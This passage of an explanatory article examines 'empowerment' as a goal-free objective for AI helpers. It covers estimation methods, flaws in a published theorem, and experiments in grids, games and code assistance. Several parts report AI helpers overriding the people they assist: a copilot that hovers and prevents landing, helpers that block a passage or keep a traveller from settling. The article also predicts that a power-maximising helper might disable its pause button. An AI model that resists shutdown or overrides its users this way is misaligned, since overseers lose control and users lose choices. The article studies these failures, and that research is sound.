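2. Extend each plan with every possible sequence of m further actions.
3. Compute the empowerment over all n + m steps, and work out how much each plan and its continuations contribute to it.
4. Group together plans that lead to overlapping sets of futures, and keep the plan with the largest contribution from each group.

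A plan that ends in death now scores poorly, because the agent's actions afterwards have no effect. With m = 1 the agent survived noticeably longer, and it did better still as m increased to 4.

In a puzzle where a box blocked a doorway, a longer look-ahead changed which plans the agent selected. The agent had four moves, no goal, and room to keep two plans. With a look-ahead of m = 3, about half of the selected plans pushed the box to one side of the doorway, and most of the others pushed it into the doorway. With m = 5, 93% of the selected plans left the box where it was, with the agent standing next to it. From there the agent could still push the box either way, which gave it 38 reachable outcomes, compared with 31 if it had already cleared the door.

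The shorter look-ahead is more useful here for someone who wants to leave the room, because the agent sometimes clears the way. With the longer look-ahead, the agent puts off the decision to keep both choices open. The test ended after four moves, so it does not show whether that agent would ever have moved the box.

### Computing empowerment over many steps

When actions have uncertain results, the standard way to compute empowerment is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It needs a model of the world that gives the probability of each end state for each sequence of actions. It starts by treating all sequences as equally likely, then measures how much each one's results differ from the average. It raises the probability of sequences with more distinctive results, lowers the probability of the others, and repeats these steps until the estimate of empowerment converges.

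Suppose an agent has three actions. Two turn a lamp on, and the third turns it off. If all three are equally likely, the lamp is on two thirds of the time, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. The "off" action has the more distinctive result, so the algorithm raises its probability to one half and lowers the other two to a quarter each. The lamp is then on half the time, and the estimate reaches the correct value of 1 bit.

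Looking further ahead is hard because the number of action sequences grows exponentially. With five actions there are 125 sequences of 3 steps, about 9.8 million of 10 steps and about 2 × 10²² of 32 steps. Most are redundant because many sequences lead to the same state. In another of Anthony and colleagues' box puzzles, 268 million sequences of 14 moves led to only 229 different states. They therefore extend the look-ahead one step at a time and keep roughly one sequence for each state reached, so the amount of computation grows with the number of states instead of the number of sequences. However, they had not applied this shortcut to the extra m steps of the soft horizon, where computation still grew exponentially.

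When positions and movements are continuous, the capacity is known exactly only in a few special cases, according to Zhao, Lu and colleagues' *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020). In one of these, actions have proportional effects and the noise follows a bell curve. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses this case as an approximation. Such an approximation is likely to be least accurate far from the starting state, where a long look-ahead depends on it most.

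Another approach is to learn an estimate. The agent practises a set of skills, each a way of acting for n steps, while a second neural network predicts from the final observation which skill the agent used. More accurate predictions give a higher estimate of mutual information. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, explain why this estimate is often too low. Earlier methods trained the predictor only on the agent's current skills, so it performed badly on new ones and underestimated how varied they were, which discouraged the agent from adopting more varied skills. Levy and colleagues also gave the predictor the settings of the policy being evaluated, which made the estimate more accurate and let their agents learn much larger sets of skills.

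## The theorem that ties long-horizon empowerment to a person's reward

Empowerment takes no account of what a person wants, so anyone who uses it as a proxy needs a reason to expect a higher score to go with more true reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Vivek Myers, Evan Ellis and colleagues, gives such a reason in a theorem about γ close to 1. The theorem is false as written, as two very small examples show, but the idea behind it is a good explanation of why a long horizon might matter.

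### Effective empowerment

Ordinary empowerment depends on the best use a person could make of her actions, while effective empowerment depends on what she actually does. An unlocked door that she never tries adds to her ordinary empowerment but not to her effective empowerment. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a hiker, who gains empowerment by climbing to a summit where many trails begin and exercises it by walking down one of them.

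Myers and colleagues measure the mutual information between the person's current action, a, and a later state, s₊. They choose how much later at random: after every step, there is a chance of 1−γ that the count stops there. Effective empowerment adds up this information over the whole interaction, giving less weight to later steps:

E = expected sum over t of γᵗ × I(aₜ ; s₊ | sₜ)

This depends only on what the person actually does, so a helper can estimate it by watching her, without working out her goal. But it also includes influence that doesn't benefit her. Suppose a traveller tosses a coin to choose between two one-way roads, each leading to a different town. Her action determines where she will live, so it carries one bit of information about her future, but she does no better than chance.

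### What the theorem states

For γ close enough to 1, and any β above 0, the theorem is

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

J is the person's discounted reward, averaged over the goals she might have and the places she might start. Here e is about 2.718, and information is measured in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). The inequality can be rearranged as J ≥ (e/β)√E. If this were true, a helper that increased a person's effective empowerment would raise a lower bound on her average reward.

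β describes how reliably she picks good actions. Myers and colleagues assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is the discounted reward she can expect after taking it. If one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, she picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5.

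The theorem assumes that her goal is random, with one unit of reward divided among all the states in the world and every possible division equally likely. The other main assumption is that every state has some chance of being reached from the starting state.

The formula for rewards contains a slip. Myers and colleagues want the average reward to be zero, and their proof requires a person's discounted total reward to lie between 0 and 1. As printed, the formula gives an average total of −49.5 in a world with two states at γ = 0.99. There are two natural corrections, and the choice between them will matter below. We can keep all rewards positive, with totals between 0 and 1, or subtract the average, so that someone who acts at random has an expected total of zero.

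### Why the proof needs a long horizon

Suppose the person can always get from anywhere to anywhere else. Whether she turns left or right today then has almost no direct effect on where she will be ten thousand steps from now, but it is evidence about what she wants. If she turns left towards the kitchen, she may well like kitchens, and if so she will probably spend a lot of time there. Over a long enough horizon, her action helps predict her future only because it is evidence about her goal. That would rule out the useless kind of influence that the coin-tossing traveller has, which is why the proof takes γ towards 1.

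The information that a person's action reveals about her goal is at most the uncertainty about a completely random action minus the uncertainty that remains about her action once we know her goal. Someone who chooses completely at random therefore reveals nothing about her goal.

A Boltzmann-rational person departs from random choice only when some actions are worth more to her than others. Because she favours the better actions, a large departure should mean that she gains a lot of reward. High effective empowerment requires actions that reveal her goal, and her actions reveal it only when her choices are far from random, so high effective empowerment should also mean that she gains a lot of reward.

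### Two small worlds where the inequality fails

The fork satisfies the reachability assumption because the traveller can reach either town from the start. But she cannot leave a town once she arrives, so her first action determines where she is ten thousand steps later. Averaged over her possible goals, she takes each road half the time. Her effective empowerment is therefore about 0.69 nats, whose square root is 0.83. J is at most 1, so at β = 1 the right-hand side is at most 1/e, or 0.37, and the inequality fails however close γ is to 1.

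*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with ordinary empowerment. It defines a person's power over a one-off choice as the sum, over all possible outcomes, of her chance of bringing each one about if she wants it. In the simplest case, if she is fully rational, empowerment is at most the logarithm of this sum. As β falls, she gets worse at bringing about the outcome she wants, and this bound eventually fails.

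The first step of the proof works if we assume that every state stays reachable from every other, given how the person and the helper actually behave, but this assumption is not enough to make the theorem hold.

Suppose a woman lives in two connected rooms and decides at each step which one to be in next. Let γ be 0.99 and β be 1, and correct the reward formula by subtracting the average. Her total discounted reward now has to fit within a range of 1, so a step in the better room is worth at most 0.01 more than a step in the other. At β = 1 she hardly responds to such a small difference, so she picks the better room at most 50.25% of the time. Her average reward J is about 0.0008, which makes the right-hand side 0.0003.

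Her actions have a small influence on the future, because one time in a hundred the later state is the next one, which she has just chosen. This influence amounts to about 0.00005 nats per action and 0.005 nats in total, so the left-hand side is 0.07, more than 200 times the right-hand side. The mismatch grows as γ approaches 1, because the left-hand side shrinks in proportion to √(1−γ) and the right-hand side in proportion to 1−γ.

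If we keep all rewards positive instead, J is about 0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.18, so the inequality holds. But it only guarantees that J is at least 0.19, and she would get 0.5 by wandering between the rooms at random. Likewise, in any finite world where all the states stay reachable from one another, effective empowerment falls to zero as γ approaches 1 with β fixed, and the inequality becomes true whether or not the helper is useful.

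β must be much larger to describe someone who acts with a purpose over a long horizon. Suppose one room gets three quarters of the unit of reward and the other a quarter. For the woman to pick the better room 90% of the time, β must be about 444 at γ = 0.99 and about 4,400 at γ = 0.999. The floor is proportional to 1/β, so it drops as the horizon grows. At β = 444, one bit of effective empowerment would guarantee an average gain over random behaviour of only 0.005, while always picking the better room would gain 0.25.

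### Which steps of the proof hold

One step in the appendix claims that if the values of the available actions all lie between 0 and 1, the entropy of a Boltzmann-rational choice is at most (β/e)² below that of a uniformly random choice. The claim is true, but its proof assumes that this gap is largest when there is one good action among many bad ones, which isn't always the case. With four actions and a small β, the gap is larger when two are good and two are bad. The bound still holds because the gap is never more than β²/8, which is slightly less than (β/e)².

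The next step of the proof applies this to sequences of actions but miscounts them. It multiplies the number of actions by the number of steps, when it should raise the number of actions to the power of the number of steps. For five actions and three steps, it allows for at most 15 sequences, but there are 125. Even with the count corrected, a fixed limit of (β/e)² doesn't hold for sequences of every length, because the person makes a separate noisy choice at each step and her departures from randomness can add up.

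The most serious error is in the step from choices to reward. The correct limit on how much an action reveals about the person's goal depends on the difference in value between the best and worst actions. The proof replaces that difference with the person's expected gain over random choice, which is smaller, so the resulting limit is tighter than the proof justifies. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other 0, and which is which depends on the person's unknown goal. At β = 1 she picks the better action 73% of the time and gains 0.23 over random choice. Her action reveals 0.11 nats about her goal, but the maximum under the proof's formula is 0.007.

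A correct version is available for a single choice:

information about the goal ≤ β × expected gain over random choice

In the example, this gives 0.11 ≤ 0.23. It keeps much of the original idea, since a person whose choices reveal her goals must be gaining something from them. But it has no square root, covers only one action, and concerns information about her goal. Extending it to her influence on future states still depends on the first step of the proof.

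The proof mishandles limits too. It considers a fixed number of actions and lets γ approach 1, but effective empowerment adds up infinitely many terms, and the number that matter grows with 1/(1−γ). A hundred terms of 0.01 add up to 1, and so do a thousand terms of 0.001, so every term can approach zero without the sum doing so. The proof also uses the same later state for every action, although the definition draws a new one each time. Finally, it establishes at best an inequality between limits, which doesn't imply its conclusion that the inequality holds for every γ close enough to 1. In the two-room example with the average subtracted from the rewards, both sides approach zero, so the inequality holds in the limit, but it is false at every γ near 1.

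The latest version of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, from January 2025, contains the theorem and proof in this form, and the project's website repeats the theorem without a correction.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the theorem to motivate a way of evaluating AI agents without setting them particular goals. The paper restates the theorem for an agent that chooses noisily among whole sequences of actions, which avoids the problem of adding up separate choices. It refers to Myers and colleagues for the detailed proofs. Its version of J also includes a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. In the two-room example, at γ = 0.99 and β = 1, that bonus is about 69, while the difference between the best and worst possible totals of real reward is 1. The inequality then holds easily, but mainly because J rewards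 acting at random.

Song and colleagues also found that effective empowerment correlated strongly with average task performance in text games, web browsing and tool use. This evidence does not depend on the theorem. But the agents were carrying out their own tasks, and a helper could raise somebody else's empowerment score in ways that an agent working alone never would.

### How this limit differs from flattening

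In the closed 5×5 room, ordinary empowerment with a long look-ahead is equally high in every cell. Effective empowerment also becomes the same in every cell as γ approaches 1, but it falls to zero. This happens because it measures the influence of a single action rather than a whole plan, and the person's later actions gradually erase that action's effect.

So a helper that maximised ordinary empowerment over a very long look-ahead would treat everyone in the room as having complete control, while one that maximised effective empowerment at γ near 1 would treat them as having almost none. Either way, the helper would have little reason to prefer one cell to another. But the traveller's fork, where she can't turn back, is still worth one bit under both measures.

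Ji and colleagues use a third version that avoids both outcomes in their examples. Their agent commits to a skill, meaning a complete way of behaving, and follows it until the random stopping time. Because the agent keeps following the skill, the skill's influence does not fade. The random stopping time also penalizes slow routes. In an 8×8 grid divided by a wall with a gap in it, the best places at γ = 0.5 were the gap and the centres of the two halves. At γ = 0.95, the best place was the gap alone, because the agent could reach either side quickly from there.

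### A sounder bound, and what it leaves out

Ji and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier theorem, prove a different bound that holds for any γ. An agent with a fixed set of skills learns its reward function, which gives each state an independent random reward from a bell curve centred on zero. The agent then picks the skill that will earn the most reward. Its average reward is at least the mutual information between skill and later state, divided by about 2. The bound has no β because the agent always picks the best skill.

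This floor can be far below the real figure. If each skill leads reliably to a different final state, and we ignore time spent at the start, two skills give a guaranteed reward of 0.34 and an actual one of 0.80. With 100 skills, the guarantee is 2.3 and the actual reward is 25. (The rewards themselves are larger in the second case, because Ji and colleagues increase their spread with the number of states.)

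A designer also cannot use a lower bound to tell which of two policies is better. Suppose one helper offers a traveller two towns and always takes her to the one she picks. Another offers ten towns, but half the time it takes her to one of the ten at random, regardless of her pick. Her rewards for the towns are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and she always picks her favourite. The first helper gives her 1 bit of influence and an average reward of 0.67. The second gives her 0.90 bits and 0.70. A helper that maximised empowerment would offer the two towns, and she would be slightly worse off. Ji and colleagues make the same point with two reliable destinations and three less reliable ones, and describe their result as a lower bound that does not rank policies.

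Another problem with the original theorem is that it gives no figure for how close γ must be to 1. That figure could depend on the world, on β and on the helper's own policy. A designer who fixes γ before training the helper therefore cannot be sure that it will be large enough for the policy that training produces. Myers and colleagues used γ = 0.9 for their own helper.

Both results also average over goals spread evenly across all states. Ji and colleagues prove that without this assumption, empowerment can be arbitrarily large with no gain in reward. For example, unlocking a thousand identical cupboards could increase the empowerment of someone who only cares about the weather without increasing her reward. They also show that a similar problem arises in continuous spaces, even for a person with ordinary tastes. A person can sit in infinitely many places on a sofa, so her choice can carry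 unlimited information, but if her reward changes smoothly with position, nearby places are all worth nearly the same to her.

A real helper usually assists one person at a time, and that person's goals don't vary at random. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) points out that the effective empowerment of a single action cannot exceed the uncertainty about what that action will be. If the person knows exactly what she wants and always takes the best route to it, her actions are completely predictable, so her effective empowerment is zero however much reward she earns. A helper could increase it only by making her less predictable.

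Myers and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with what a particular person wants. They give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then go to far fewer places on holiday. That decision looks like a loss if all possible goals are weighted equally, and a longer horizon would count more years of the loss.

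## Experiments with AI helpers that maximise a person's options

The proved bounds give designers little to rely on, so the case for these helpers depends largely on experiments. Franzmeyer and colleagues varied both the look-ahead and the helper's discount factor, while Myers and colleagues varied only the discount factor. Other researchers chose one horizon and compared their helper with other kinds of assistance, so their results help show whether such a helper can be useful, but not whether a longer horizon makes it more useful.

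### The Dead End experiment

Franzmeyer and colleagues call the agent that needs help the leader. Their helper did not know the leader's goal. It earned reward for the leader's freedom of choice, which they defined in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader could be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the uncertainty about the leader's state after n steps, given how the leader actually behaves.
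- Immediate choice is the uncertainty about the leader's very next action.

Immediate choice is the easiest to compute because the helper doesn't need to predict where any action leads, but it doesn't account for anything beyond the leader's next action. It also depends on how strongly the leader favours some actions over others. A leader that moves in each of four directions equally often scores 2 bits. A leader that goes north 97% of the time, and in each other direction 1% of the time, scores 0.24 bits, even if no direction is blocked.

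In the Dead End scenario, mentioned earlier, the helper could block the way to the leader's goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried look-aheads of 1, 3 and 12 steps and helper discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. With the discount factor at 0.7, the helper blocked the leader when its look-ahead was short and stepped aside when it was long, so the look-ahead made the difference. An agent in a dead end has few places to go in the next step, but given enough steps it can walk back out and go somewhere else, so the passage no longer looks like a trap when reachable places are counted over more steps.

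The discount factor matters too. In the house with the blocked hallway, these are the total scores at the two discount factors from the experiment:

| Proxy | Helper's action | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms within 1 move | Stand aside | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| Rooms within 1 move | Block | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| Rooms within 3 moves | Stand aside | 7.8 | 23.3 |
| Rooms within 3 moves | Block | 4.4 | 13.3 |

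With the short look-ahead, a designer could stop the blocking by lowering γ to 0.1, but the helper would then let the woman through only because it ignores what happens after the present step. That would also make it bad at any job that takes time. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested a Door scenario, in which the helper could open a door for the leader. If the helper needs three steps to reach a door, the benefit of opening it has a weight of 0.001 at γ = 0.1 and 0.34 at γ = 0.7. At the lower weight, even a tiny penalty for walking, or a little noise in training, could be enough to stop the helper from opening the door.

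Even a γ of 0.7 gives an effective horizon of only about 3.3 steps, which is short by most standards. So the helper that stepped aside was not planning far ahead. It did not need to, because its score for the present moment already accounted for where the leader could be 12 steps later.

The right value of n depends on the building. In a passage 20 cells long, a leader at the far end could not get out within 12 steps, so the count would again be lower than in an open area. A designer who copied n = 12 from a small grid to a large one could bring the blocking back.

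Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested their helpers in a foraging game and a game of tag. Across the three environments, they found that the helpers did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and in some cases better.

### Freeing a trapped person

*AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), by Yuqing Du and colleagues, compares empowerment with the more usual approach of guessing what the person wants. In one test, a simulated person stood at the centre of a grid with a block on each side. She always moved greedily towards a goal the helper could not see, and only the helper could move the blocks. To score a position, the helper simulated 1,000 random sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks.

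Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

| Kind of help | Trials in which she reached the goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Helper knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Helper guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Helper guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
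| Helper guesses among all cells | 50% | 2.27 |
| Helper maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The helpers that guessed the person's goal failed when they put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the helper no new evidence, so nothing moved again. A helper that maximised her empowerment would have moved the block away, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

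Whether empowerment was the better method depends on the evaluation horizon. Suppose the person gets one unit of reward on arrival, multiplied by γ for each step she has to wait. If we treat every successful trial as taking the average time, guessing among all cells is worth 0.5 × γ^2.27 and empowerment is worth γ^4.8. Guessing is better when γ is below about 0.76, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about four steps or fewer. If she is more patient, empowerment is better because it always gets her to the goal, though more slowly. But if the helper can narrow her goal down to two candidates, one of which is right, guessing is better at every γ.

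Random simulations take too long when a real person is waiting, so Du and colleagues also tried a faster substitute for empowerment. They simulated a few random sequences and measured the variance, or spread, of the end positions. In the same test, the person still reached her goal every time but took 6.71 steps on average. In a similar test with the person trapped in a corner, the substitute failed in 1% of trials because it led the helper to block the goal.

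A helper that maximises the variance of a person's possible end points can favour fewer options if they are further apart. Two end points at −10 and 10 on a line have a variance of 100, while eleven evenly spaced points from −5 to 5 have a variance of 10, so the helper would choose the two extreme outcomes over the eleven moderate ones.

### Hovering in the lunar lander

Du and colleagues used this substitute in Lunar Lander, a video game that people find very hard. The player steers a spacecraft with a main thruster and two side thrusters and tries to land between two flags. A software copilot received the craft's position and motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the landing site. It could override an input that it rated much worse than the best alternative. Its reward combined a term for landing successfully with a weighted empowerment bonus, which it calculated by simulating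 ten random flights from the current state.

The bonus helped most of the simulated pilots. A pilot that pressed the wrong control 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of attempts on its own, 8.5% with a copilot that had no bonus, and 30.7% with a copilot that had one. With a pilot that tended to repeat its last input, the bonus made almost no difference (it landed in 38.4% of attempts without the bonus and 37.3% with it).

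Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each kind of copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The copilots were half-trained at the start and kept learning during play. The average success rate was 17% without the bonus and 33% with it. With the bonus, players also agreed more strongly that the copilot had made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They reported somewhat more control over the craft, but that difference was not significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. In their comments, players said the copilot steadied the craft but somewhat limited their own use of the side thrusters.

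The bonus worked best with a small weight of 0.001, from a range of 0.00001 to 10. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a steady craft in mid-air can still go in many directions, unlike a landed one. At the extreme, the copilot prevented landing altogether.

A defender of empowerment might answer that the game was too short, and that landing looks like a loss of options only because the game stops there. In real life, a pilot who lands can climb out, refuel and fly somewhere else, while one who hovers will eventually run out of fuel.

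This reply is reasonable, but "too short" could refer to three different horizons, and lengthening them would have different effects. Suppose that landing is worth 100 points once, that hovering has an empowerment score of 1 at every step, and that the weight on the bonus is w. Landing is then worth 100 and hovering indefinitely is worth w/(1−γ), so the copilot hovers if w is greater than 100(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 it starts to hover when w reaches 10, and at γ = 0.99 it starts when w reaches 1. Giving the copilot a longer optimisation horizon within the same game would therefore make hovering more tempting, since it collects the bonus again and again but can land only once. (The game penalises players who run out of time, but a penalty 1,000 steps away has a weight of only about 0.00004 at γ = 0.99.)

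A longer look-ahead would not help within the game either, because the game ends at landing. The defender needs a longer episode, in which the world continues after landing, and a look-ahead long enough to reach the things a pilot can do on the ground. Du and colleagues compared different weights, not different horizons, so their results don't show whether this would have worked. Every simulator has to stop somewhere, and a designer has to know what the person would do next to decide where it can safely stop.

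### Learning a person's influence from experience

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces random simulations with a learned estimate of effective empowerment. The method repeats four steps:

1. The person and the helper act together, and the system stores what happened.
2. One neural network learns to pick out the state that really followed, some random number of steps later, from a batch of other states. It sees the current state, the helper's action and the person's action.
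3. Another network learns the same task without seeing the person's action.
4. The helper learns to choose actions that lead to a large gap between the two networks' scores for what really followed.

The gap measures how much the person's action helps to predict her future. Suppose she has a 60% chance of being in the study later if she turns left now, and a 30% chance on average over everything she might do. If she turns left and ends up in the study, the helper earns log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69 nats. If her choice makes no difference to her chance of being there, the helper earns nothing.

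Myers and colleagues first used the block grid from *AvE* and added more blocks. With two blocks, both methods eventually did about equally well, though the new method learned more slowly. With more blocks, the new method did much better, and the older method did worse than a helper that moved at random.

They then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for preparing dishes. The person was again simulated, this time by a program trained to imitate human players. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

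| Kitchen | New method | Random helper | Helper that infers rewards | *AvE* method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 59.36 | 60.33 | 36.71 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 6.02 | 5.96 | 5.69 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 69.26 | 39.24 | 5.13 |

The new method beat the random helper by 21% to 40%. The random helper is a weak baseline, but in Cramped Room it scored well above both older methods, with more than ten times the score of the older empowerment method. A helper that tries to increase someone's options using a poor estimate of them can therefore do much worse than one that acts at random.

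This improvement can't be credited to the longer horizon. Myers and colleagues write that earlier methods modelled empowerment over only one time step, but Du and colleagues define it over a sequence of several actions and simulate several steps to estimate it. The two methods also differ in what they measure, since the older one estimates how widely random behaviour could spread and the newer one estimates how much the person's actual behaviour matters.

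In Coordination Ring, the helper waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one too, even though another pot was already nearly full. Myers and colleagues present this as following the person's lead. It also shows how the proxy differs from the true reward, because a cook who wanted soup soon might have preferred help with the nearly full pot.

#### A greedy helper against a patient one

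Myers and colleagues also ran one comparison that isolates the horizon of the helper's own learning. They lowered its discount factor, γ, from their usual 0.9 to 0, so that the helper always took whichever action empowered the person most at that moment. They report that this greedy helper "vastly underperforms" the usual one.

To see why, suppose the helper needs three moves to clear a path through the blocks, and the first two don't give the person any more influence. With γ = 0, the helper has no reason to make those two moves, but with γ = 0.9, a gain in influence two steps later keeps 81% of its weight, so the helper has a good reason to start.

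A longer optimisation horizon makes a helper better at getting what its proxy rewards. A high discount factor made the helper willing to clear a path in the block grid, but to block the leader in the Dead End experiment. This is because the proxy rewarded clearing a path in the block grid, whereas in Dead End it rewarded keeping the leader out of the passage. Whether the person benefits depends on what the proxy measures, which includes the proxy's look-ahead.

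The comparison also covers only two values, both far from the limit the theorem is about. The result doesn't imply that 0.99 would have been better than 0.9.

Myers and colleagues did not test their helper with real people. They also note that a helper that can restrict what it observes might find a way to raise its score without helping the person.

### A metric of long-term power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals instead of information. Their helper considers every goal g that a person might have and estimates V(g), her chance of achieving it, allowing for her mistakes and for what she expects other people to do. It then computes her power in bits. With the settings they used in their experiment, the formula is

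W = log₂ (sum over all goals g of V(g)²)

Squaring the chances gives more weight to outcomes she can reach reliably. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, her power is 1 bit. If she can instead choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, there are four possible outcomes, but she can get each only half the time. The sum is then 4 × 0.25 = 1, so her power is 0 bits.

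This method has separate discount factors for the person and the helper. The person's reduces V for goals that take her a long time to achieve, so it acts as a look-ahead. A goal that takes 21 steps adds 0.67 to the sum at a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 0.015 at 0.9, while a goal that takes one step adds 1 in both cases. The helper's discount factor sets its optimisation horizon. (The full objective also combines the power of several people, with extra weight on those who have the least.)

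Unlike ordinary empowerment, this measure can fall when a person gets more options, because she also has more chances to pick the wrong one. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, for a Boltzmann-rational person and with the exponent of 2 above, the measure is highest at about e^β − 1 options, which is 19 at β = 3. That may still be too many for her, since she would get the option she wanted only 53% of the time, compared with 83% if she had five. The helper would still choose 19, because 19 × 0.53² is greater than 5 × 0.83².

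Heitzig and Potham also worked out how the helper would respond to orders. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying, because asking gives the person a chance to correct a mistake and, if the action is irreversible, keeps the decision open for longer. It would ask more often as either discount factor rose. In a minimal model where the person's discount factor is 0.99, the helper's is 0 and the person makes errors 10% of the time, the helper would ask twice before acting. It would eventually obey, since otherwise the person would never really have had the choice. Two questions are probably welcome before demolishing a house but a nuisance before turning on a light, and a designer who lengthened the horizons to make the helper more careful about the house would also get more questions about the light.

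Some other predictions are less reassuring. A helper built to increase a person's future power would usually let her pause it but not destroy it, because it could not help her once destroyed. If it estimated that its help was very valuable, it might even disable the pause button.

The experiment used one small grid, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. The helper did not know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the helper learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and then move out of the person's way.

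Both discount factors were 0.99. Heitzig and Potham chose this value to encourage far-sighted behaviour and did not try others. A much lower value for the helper would probably have stopped it from fetching the key. In a hypothetical case where fetching the key and getting to the door took 15 steps, the benefit would keep 86% of its weight at γ = 0.99 but less than 0.5% at γ = 0.7. The experiment does not show where between those two values the helper's behaviour would have changed.

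### A coding assistant that leaves decisions to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies empowerment to a language model that suggests code as a person programs. The model learned to write only what it was confident any programmer would write next and to leave the rest to the person, whereas most coding assistants try to complete as much of the task as possible. The training used existing text written by people and needed no ratings of the model's answers.

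The idea follows from the limit on effective empowerment described earlier. A programmer exerts no influence by typing a line that everyone would type. Once the assistant has typed it for her, her next action is more likely to be a real choice.

The assistant therefore looks ahead only as far as the programmer's next real choice. That distance may be long in a routine stretch of code and very short at the start of a new function. It shrinks quickly as uncertainty builds up. If each word is 95% predictable, the chance of predicting ten in a row is only about 60%. Training on predictable text does not directly teach the assistant to consider what happens after the programmer chooses, such as whether the finished program works or whether she can still understand it next month. In practice this is a short-horizon proxy, although the theory behind it concerns long horizons.

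In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and their acceptance rate for its suggestions was 31% higher. With one preference per person, 78% corresponds to 14 people out of 18. If preferences were a coin toss, a result at least that favourable would occur about 1.5% of the time, which matches the reported p-value of 0.015. (Counting equally lopsided results in either direction doubles this to 3%.)

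The preference result is more informative than the acceptance result. An assistant that suggests only what nearly everyone would write should have more of its suggestions accepted, whether or not it is more useful. Participants' preference for the assistant as a whole is harder to explain this way, because they could have preferred one that did more of the work.

The study compared two assistants and did not vary how far ahead either looked. Its evaluation horizon was also short, because people accept a suggestion within seconds and can say which assistant they prefer after a single session. It would take months of use to find out whether leaving the decisions to programmers keeps their skills sharp or merely slows them down on a long project.

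## How long horizons can make empowerment a worse proxy

The experiments above took place in small grids and short games, where a person has little time to use the options she gains. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) makes a bolder claim about whole lifetimes. He argues that over a long enough horizon, almost all human values lead to the same plan, which is to gain knowledge, health, wealth and influence. An AI system would then need to learn only people's short-term values, because empowering people would take care of the long term.

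### Cannell's argument

According to Cannell, at least one of these four statements must be true:

1. In realistic environments, different goals do not converge on empowerment.
2. Seeking approximate empowerment is not useful for a general AI system.
3. Such a system will not learn models of itself and others.
4. A selfish system and an altruistic one differ only in whose empowerment they maximise.

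He finds the first three implausible, so he accepts the fourth. A commenter objected that all four could be false, and the post doesn't rule this out. An altruistic system might need to know what a person wants as well as whose options to increase.

The argument depends mainly on the idea that goals converge, which Thorstad disputes. In the comments, Cannell gives a more exact version of the argument, claiming that as γ approaches 1, a planner that maximises the discounted sum of a person's power will choose roughly the same plans as one that maximises the discounted sum of her true reward. He gives no proof, and accepts that the claim fails for some people's values, such as those of a person who wants to die.

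At the fork, most people with different tastes would agree on which road is better but disagree on which town is better. As γ approaches 1, nearly all of the traveller's reward comes from the town, so a long horizon gives the most weight to the choice they disagree about.

Suppose the traveller can now wait at the junction indefinitely. She has four possible futures there (staying, or settling in any of the three towns), so her empowerment is 2 bits. In a town it is 0, because she can't leave. A helper that maximises her empowerment will therefore keep her at the junction. With uniform tastes, on average the junction is worth 0.5 per step and her favourite of the four places is worth 0.8. Being kept at the junction therefore lowers her discounted total by an average of 2.7 at γ = 0.9 and 29.7 at γ = 0.99.

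Charlie Steiner raised this problem in the comments, writing that an AI system that only wants him to have power would oppose his exercising it, because he might use it up. He compared changing values to rivers running downhill, and the desire for power to the ocean that too many of them reach. A person whose values had all turned into a desire for power would have lost whatever made them different from anyone else.

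### Spending options

Cannell replies that people who seem to give up options are often exchanging them for others. A tourist who pays for a submarine trip has less money, but she gains knowledge and a story to tell her friends. He admits that some spending does reduce empowerment, such as buying an expensive meal to eat alone.

He also suggests giving the AI system the same discount rate as the person, so that it accepts some long-term losses for her sake. A commenter doubted that anyone could choose the right cut-off, because the system would be short-sighted if it were too short and would never let her spend her money if it were too long. At the junction, no choice of γ makes the helper prefer settling. Waiting gives her 2 bits at the next step and settling gives her 0, so the helper prefers waiting at every γ above 0 and is indifferent at γ = 0.

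His main answer is to combine empowerment with learned short-term values. Suppose the helper has learned that the traveller gets 0.5 per step at the junction and 0.9 in her favourite town. The helper adds up her reward over the next T steps, ignoring discounting, plus one point for each bit of empowerment she has at the end. Settling is worth 0.9T and waiting is worth 0.5T + 2, so the helper lets her settle only if T is more than 5. If it plans four steps ahead and replans after every step, she waits forever.

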